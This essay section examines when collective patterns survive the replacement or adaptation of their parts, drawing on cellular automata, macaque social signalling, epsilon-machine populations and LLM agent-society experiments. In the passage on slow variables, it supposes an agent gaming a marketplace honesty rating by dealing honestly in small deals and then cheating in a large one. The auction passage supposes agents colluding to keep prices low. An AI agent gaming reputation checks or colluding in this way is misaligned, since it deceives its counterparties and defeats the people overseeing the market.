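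An observer could enlarge the state again to include how learning rules change, and then how engineers choose new models. But each addition needs its own data, and the description grows towards the full micro-description it was meant to replace. Enlarging the state is therefore most useful when few things change, they change by a known rule, and the records already cover the conditions the observer wants to predict.

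## What lets a pattern outlast changes in its components?

An observer who cannot track every change in a system's parts can still predict the system if the pattern they rely on doesn't depend on those changes. Ladyman gives the example of galaxies, which stay much the same for billions of years while stars form and die inside them. A glider soon leaves behind all the cells it started on. Both patterns survive turnover, in which new parts replace old ones and respond as the old ones did. New stars obey the same physics as old ones, and every cell follows the same rule. A pattern that survives turnover may not survive adaptation, in which the parts come to respond differently.

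Changing the rule of the Game of Life shows the difference. Suppose an unlit cell also turns on when it has exactly six lit neighbours. This makes no difference to a lone glider, which has only five lit cells. Now suppose that an unlit cell turns on when it has exactly five lit neighbours, as well as when it has three. The glider has such a cell in its middle, and it disappears within five ticks:

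```
tick 0    tick 1    tick 2    tick 3    tick 4    tick 5
.#.       ...       .#.       .#.       ...       ...
..#       ###       #.#       .#.       .##       ...
###       .##       ...       ..#       ...       ...
...       .#.       .##       ...       ...       ...
```

So the glider survives any amount of turnover and one kind of adaptation, but not another. Ladyman notes that any law describes a real system only while nothing disturbs the system or its surroundings too much. Anyone who claims a pattern will last therefore needs to say which changes it can withstand.

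### When selection brings a pattern back

Dennett describes regularities that fall between planets obeying physical laws and people consciously following rules. Selection preserves these regularities because they are good design, which "self-designing systems" tend to discover. Birds' wings, for example, conform to the principles of aerodynamics, although nothing in a bird represents those principles. If a rule is the best way to do something, parts that change to do it better will tend to arrive at the same rule. Adaptation can even strengthen such a pattern. An observer who predicts a chess program's moves by looking for the best one will be right more often after a stronger program replaces it.

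Whether optimisation has this effect on AI agents depends partly on whether the best behaviour stays the same when other agents change. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, an agent that values the item at 90 should bid 90 whatever its rival does. If the rival bids 40, the agent wins and pays 40. If the rival bids 100, the agent loses, but winning would have meant paying 100 for something worth 90. Better agents should therefore keep learning to bid what the item is worth to them, whoever trains them.

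If the winner instead pays its own bid, the agent should bid just over 40 against a rival who bids 40, and just over 60 against one who bids 60. The others can then exploit any regularity in one agent's bids, as in rock–paper–scissors, and further training may remove it. Honest bidding in the other auction isn't guaranteed to last either, because agents that meet repeatedly might learn to take turns winning at low prices.

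Optimisation also removes regularities that come from the agents' weaknesses. For example, GPT-4o agents follow the majority less strongly in larger groups, which Itkin linked to difficulty in counting. Forecasts based on this pattern would probably fail once developers released a model that counts better.

Selection can also favour different behaviour in different groups. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which twelve agents, all running the same language model, repeatedly decided how much to give one another. The more successful half survived each game, and new agents read the survivors' advice and scores before writing their own strategies. Outcomes varied between runs of the same model, which Vallinder and Hughes attribute to sensitivity to initial conditions. An observer who knew the model and the selection rule would therefore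 still have to watch each group to find out how generous it became.

### Variables that change slowly

A pattern can also last because the parts rely on it. *Multiple time-scales and the developmental dynamics of social systems* (Flack, 2012) describes a captive group of pigtailed macaques with 48 socially mature members. The outcome of a fight between two of them depends partly on passing circumstances, such as tiredness or whether an ally is nearby. A monkey that has lost to another often enough to expect further defeats begins to bare its teeth silently at that opponent during peaceful encounters. This signals that it will give way in future conflicts, and the two then fight less.

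Over four months, fight outcomes changed 292 times among the 761 pairs of monkeys that fought, while the direction of signalling reversed only twice among the 704 pairs that signalled. A single signal therefore predicts the next fight better than the result of a single fight does. Flack's data come from a period that counted as stable because no reversal changed any monkey's power, so the difference between fights and signals may be larger than usual.

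Flack measures a monkey's power by multiplying the number of signals it receives by the number of monkeys that send them. Twelve signals from six monkeys give a score of 72, while twelve from two give 24. Power should change even more slowly than the signals, since signalling usually has to change between many pairs of monkeys before a score moves much. The most powerful monkeys can break up other monkeys' fights at almost no risk to themselves. When researchers temporarily stopped them from doing this, social interactions became riskier and the group became more cliquish. So the group's organisation depended on a few particular members continuing to behave as before.

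The forecasting service from the previous section shows how a slow variable can stabilise a group. The selling agents' response to a forecast f made the price 100 − k(f − 100), and with k = 1.25 the errors grew when each price became the next forecast. Suppose the service instead moves its forecast only a tenth of the way towards the latest price. The agents respond as strongly as before, but the forecast changes more gradually. Starting from 110, the next forecasts are 107.8, 106.0 and 104.7, and they continue to approach 100. The forecasts approach 100 for any k below 19.

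Flack (2017) argues in *Coarse-graining as a downward causation mechanism* that this kind of feedback is strong only when the group-level variable predicts the system's future and withstands small disturbances. Nearly all the parts also have to use the variable and roughly agree on its value. They don't have to respond to it in the same way, and Flack suspects that too much uniformity in strategy would make a group more sensitive to disturbances. This sensitivity could be a problem for AI agents that all run the same model.

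A slow variable stops helping if the parts learn as fast as it changes. Suppose a marketplace rates each selling agent by its honesty over its last 50 deals. If a developer retrains an agent every 200 deals, the rating is based entirely on the current version about three-quarters of the time. If the developer retrains it every ten deals, the rating averages about five versions and may be a poor guide to the current one.

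An agent that learns how the rating works could also exploit the delay, for example by behaving honestly in 50 small deals and then cheating in a large one. Updating the rating faster would limit this but make it noisier. Flack sees a similar trade-off among the macaques, whose power structure must change slowly enough to be useful for prediction but fast enough to keep up with their fighting abilities. She also expects a variable that no longer matches the underlying behaviour to fail eventually, though one that changes very slowly may take longer to do so. A long period of stability is therefore only limited evidence that a pattern will continue.

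### Limits from outside

Some patterns last because something outside the parts limits what the parts can do. Suppose each agent has $100 and divides it at random between two goods. If the first good costs $5, agents buy ten units of it on average, and if the price doubles, they buy five. If the agents learn to choose differently, these averages may change, but the budget still prevents any agent from buying more than 20 units at the lower price or ten at the higher one.

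A network can limit agents in the same way. If no link connects two groups, an opinion cannot spread from one to the other, whichever model the agents run. Such limits last only while someone enforces them, and agents may escape them by learning to borrow money or to open a new channel of communication.

A pattern that comes entirely from limits outside the agents can be very reliable without being evidence about how the agents behave. Okun's law in EconAgent, for example, still held when Itkin replaced the agents with coin tosses. A forecaster can safely use the law in that economy, but its survival is no reason to expect other patterns there to survive.

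### Machines that build one another

Crutchfield and Olof Görnerup simulated populations in which no individual part lasts. The parts are small epsilon-machines that read one string of 0s and 1s and write another. In the simulations that Crutchfield and Görnerup, in *Objects That Make Objects*, describe, each step works as follows:

1. Pick two machines at random and join them, so that one reads what the other writes. Reduce the result to the smallest machine that does the same thing.
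2. With a fixed probability, called the influx rate, skip this and generate a random machine.
3. Put the new machine in the place of a randomly chosen member of the population.

No outside rule rewards any machine, so when no new machines enter the population, a type stays common only if other machines keep producing it. Görnerup and Crutchfield give an example with three types in *Hierarchical Self-Organization in the Finitary Process Soup*. A copies any string. B and C accept only alternating strings, such as 0101. B swaps their 0s and 1s, while C copies them unchanged.

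| Joined with | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | B | C |
| B | B | C | B |
| C | C | B | C |

Only a pair of As can make another A. If each type starts with a third of a large population, Görnerup and Crutchfield's equation gives A a share of 1/9 after one round and 1/81 after two. B and C continue to produce each other in equal numbers. They form what Görnerup and Crutchfield call a meta-machine, a connected set of types that produce only types in the set, where each type is produced by some pair. A meta-machine can outlive all its individual members because each replacement belongs to a type already in the set.

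In one simulation, Crutchfield and Görnerup used only single-state machines, of which there are 15 types. A population of 100,000 settled into a network of nine types in steady proportions. Over a million steps, each place in the population changed occupants about ten times on average. A single-state machine has zero statistical complexity, so all the organisation lay in which machines produced which others.

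Larger machines behaved differently. In populations of 500 that started with random two-state machines and had no influx, almost all the original types disappeared, and a meta-machine of four types took over. When chance removed the last member of one type, the set quickly collapsed to two types and eventually to one, which copied itself. The collapse was irreversible because the surviving machines could not produce the missing types.

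A steady influx of random machines prevented this. In populations of 100, the network of interactions was most complex when about one new machine in ten was random. At that rate, the network's maximum complexity also grew slowly, by roughly one bit every 1,300 steps. A much higher influx broke up the chains of production. The most complex networks consisted of fairly simple machines that could combine with many others, while more complex machines were too specialised to support such networks.

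When a meta-machine survives the loss of its members, that is turnover, since the new machines do exactly what the old ones did. The simulations with influx are closer to adaptation, because newcomers can do new things. In those simulations, the network's measured complexity persists, but it can do so even if no particular network does. Knowing that the complexity would stay high would therefore help little in predicting which types would be common later.

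### Swapping the language model

In AI simulations, experimenters can replace every agent at once by changing the language model. Kuroki, Tian and colleagues (2025) did this with EconAgent in *Shachi*. They kept everything else the same, including the rules for taxes and interest rates, and ran 100 agents for 240 months with each of several widely used models. The Phillips curve and Okun's law appeared every time, but the Phillips curves implied different baseline rates of unemployment, and the slope of Okun's law varied. GPT-4.1 Nano produced consistently higher unemployment, and GPT-4.1 produced much stronger growth.

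The form of each law therefore stayed the same, but its parameters changed. The form of the Phillips curve is its downward slope, and its parameters are its steepness and position. If the relationship is a straight line, a forecaster who knows the form has to re-estimate only two numbers after a change of model. Until then, forecasts based on the old numbers may be badly wrong. El and colleagues' opinion rule likewise had the same form for four language models but different weights.

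The survival of a form can be weak evidence if the form rules out few outcomes. A prediction only of whether a curve slopes up or down would be right half the time by luck. The Phillips curve's survival is more informative than that of Okun's law because the curve depends on what the agents do. But in Itkin's version of the economy, the curve was much weaker when the model answered without a reasoning step, so a law can survive a change of model and still depend on whether the agents reason before they decide.

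Kuroki and colleagues also used one model throughout each run, so they showed that the curves form again in a population of new agents, but not that the curves would survive if half the agents changed in month 120. They also swapped models in role-played conversations, where replacing GPT-4o-mini with Gemini-2.5-flash lowered the average relationship score from 3.36 to 2.88. This is weak evidence of a difference between the models, because the standard deviation for GPT-4o-mini was 0.62 and the two models ran with different randomness settings.

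Sometimes a pattern survives an even bigger change of components. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports that cooperation among language model agents fell at first and later levelled off, as it does among people, although the individual agents did not behave like individual people. Many different rules for individual behavior could produce the same average curve. This may help the pattern persist, but it also means we can't infer much from the curve about how the group would respond to something new.

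The broadest comparison is less encouraging. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) covers 9,115 runs of twelve models and classes only one finding as robust, that groups form conventions. Changing the information agents received altered their behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons, while changing only its presentation did so in 8 of 71. Occasionally, though, presentation had a large effect. Writing a persona as a table instead of a sentence stopped one model from forming conventions, and reversing the order of two listed actions cut cooperation by 58 points in another.

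### Agents that remember

Agents can adapt even when the model stays the same, because their memories affect how they respond. Kuroki and colleagues took GPT-4o-mini agents from EconAgent and tested them for 30 cognitive biases without clearing their memories. These agents valued things they already owned more highly, and were less sensitive to losses, than agents without such memories. Agents from a simulated social network developed different biases, including stronger favouritism towards their own group. Replacing an experienced agent with a fresh copy of the same model might therefore change the group's behaviour, even though it looks like simple turnover.

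Memory can also change the form of a group-level pattern. *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026) describes agents, run on Gemini 2.0 Flash, that move around a plane and play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. With short memories, the agents formed stable cooperative clusters. With longer memories, the clusters repeatedly formed and collapsed, and with longer memories still, the agents scattered and mostly defected. A law describing the stable clusters could not be made to fit the scattered agents just by adjusting its numbers. The agents' written reasoning also became more negative about past events as memory length increased.

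Agents with memories can still form regular patterns. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), 50 such agents chose whom to contact on three platforms, without assigned tasks or a preset network, and a reproducible social structure emerged. Its recurrence across runs with similar agents is evidence that it survives turnover. The evidence for persistence would be much stronger if the structure also survived a change in how the agents learn.

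### How to test for persistence

Swapping components is most informative if the experimenter does it gradually during a run. A control group should replace the same number of agents with copies of the original model, including their memories, to measure the effect of turnover alone. Small swaps can be misleading because some patterns fail suddenly. In the consensus experiments that Itkin re-examined, a small lead grew only if β, the strength of majority-following, was above 1. Suppose the original agents have β = 2 and the replacements have β = 0.5. If everyone sees everyone's opinion, a small lead grows as long as the average β is above 1, which is true until two-thirds of the agents have been replaced. An experimenter who stopped after replacing half of them would wrongly conclude that the swap doesn't affect the pattern.

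Retraining some of the agents is a separate test, because it gives them a chance to exploit how the others behave. An experimenter could reward a few traders for profit, let them learn within the market, and then let the remaining traders learn to respond. If a regularity returns after several such rounds, selection probably supports it. One that disappears may have depended on nobody trying to profit from it.

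*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) points out that different social processes can produce the same behaviour with different prospects of lasting. An intervention that takes a group outside its past behaviour can help tell these processes apart. For example, everyone in one group might choose option A because they expect the others to do so, while everyone in a second group simply prefers A. If an experimenter makes a third of each group choose B, the rest of the first group may switch too, but the rest of the second probably won't. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) checks whether an intervention's effect stays stable across models and wordings, which is a stricter test than checking whether the original pattern reappears.

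Ladyman's requirement of independent measurements suggests looking for the pattern in a second kind of data. In the two groups above, an experimenter could record agents' choices and also ask them what they expect others to choose. If a supposed convention shows up in the choices but not in the expectations, it may be only a shared preference. Repeating both measurements after a model swap would show whether the convention had survived or the new agents just happened to like the same option.

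Finally, an observer should track prediction error over time. If the chance of leaving block B in the earlier three-state chain rises from 0.3 to 0.4, 200 ticks spent in B will usually reveal the change, because the number of exits will be about three standard deviations above what the old rate predicts. Slow drift requires longer records. *Emergence World* (2026) provides one design for such a study, with five worlds of ten agents that run for 15 simulated days. The worlds differ only in their underlying models, and one world uses a mixture of four models.

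When the prediction error rises, the observer can refit the same law to recent data. If refitting restores the law's accuracy, only the parameters have changed. If it doesn't, the observer can check whether a predictor with access to the individual agents still forecasts the group well. If that predictor does, the macro-description now leaves out information that matters for the forecast, and the observer needs a different description.
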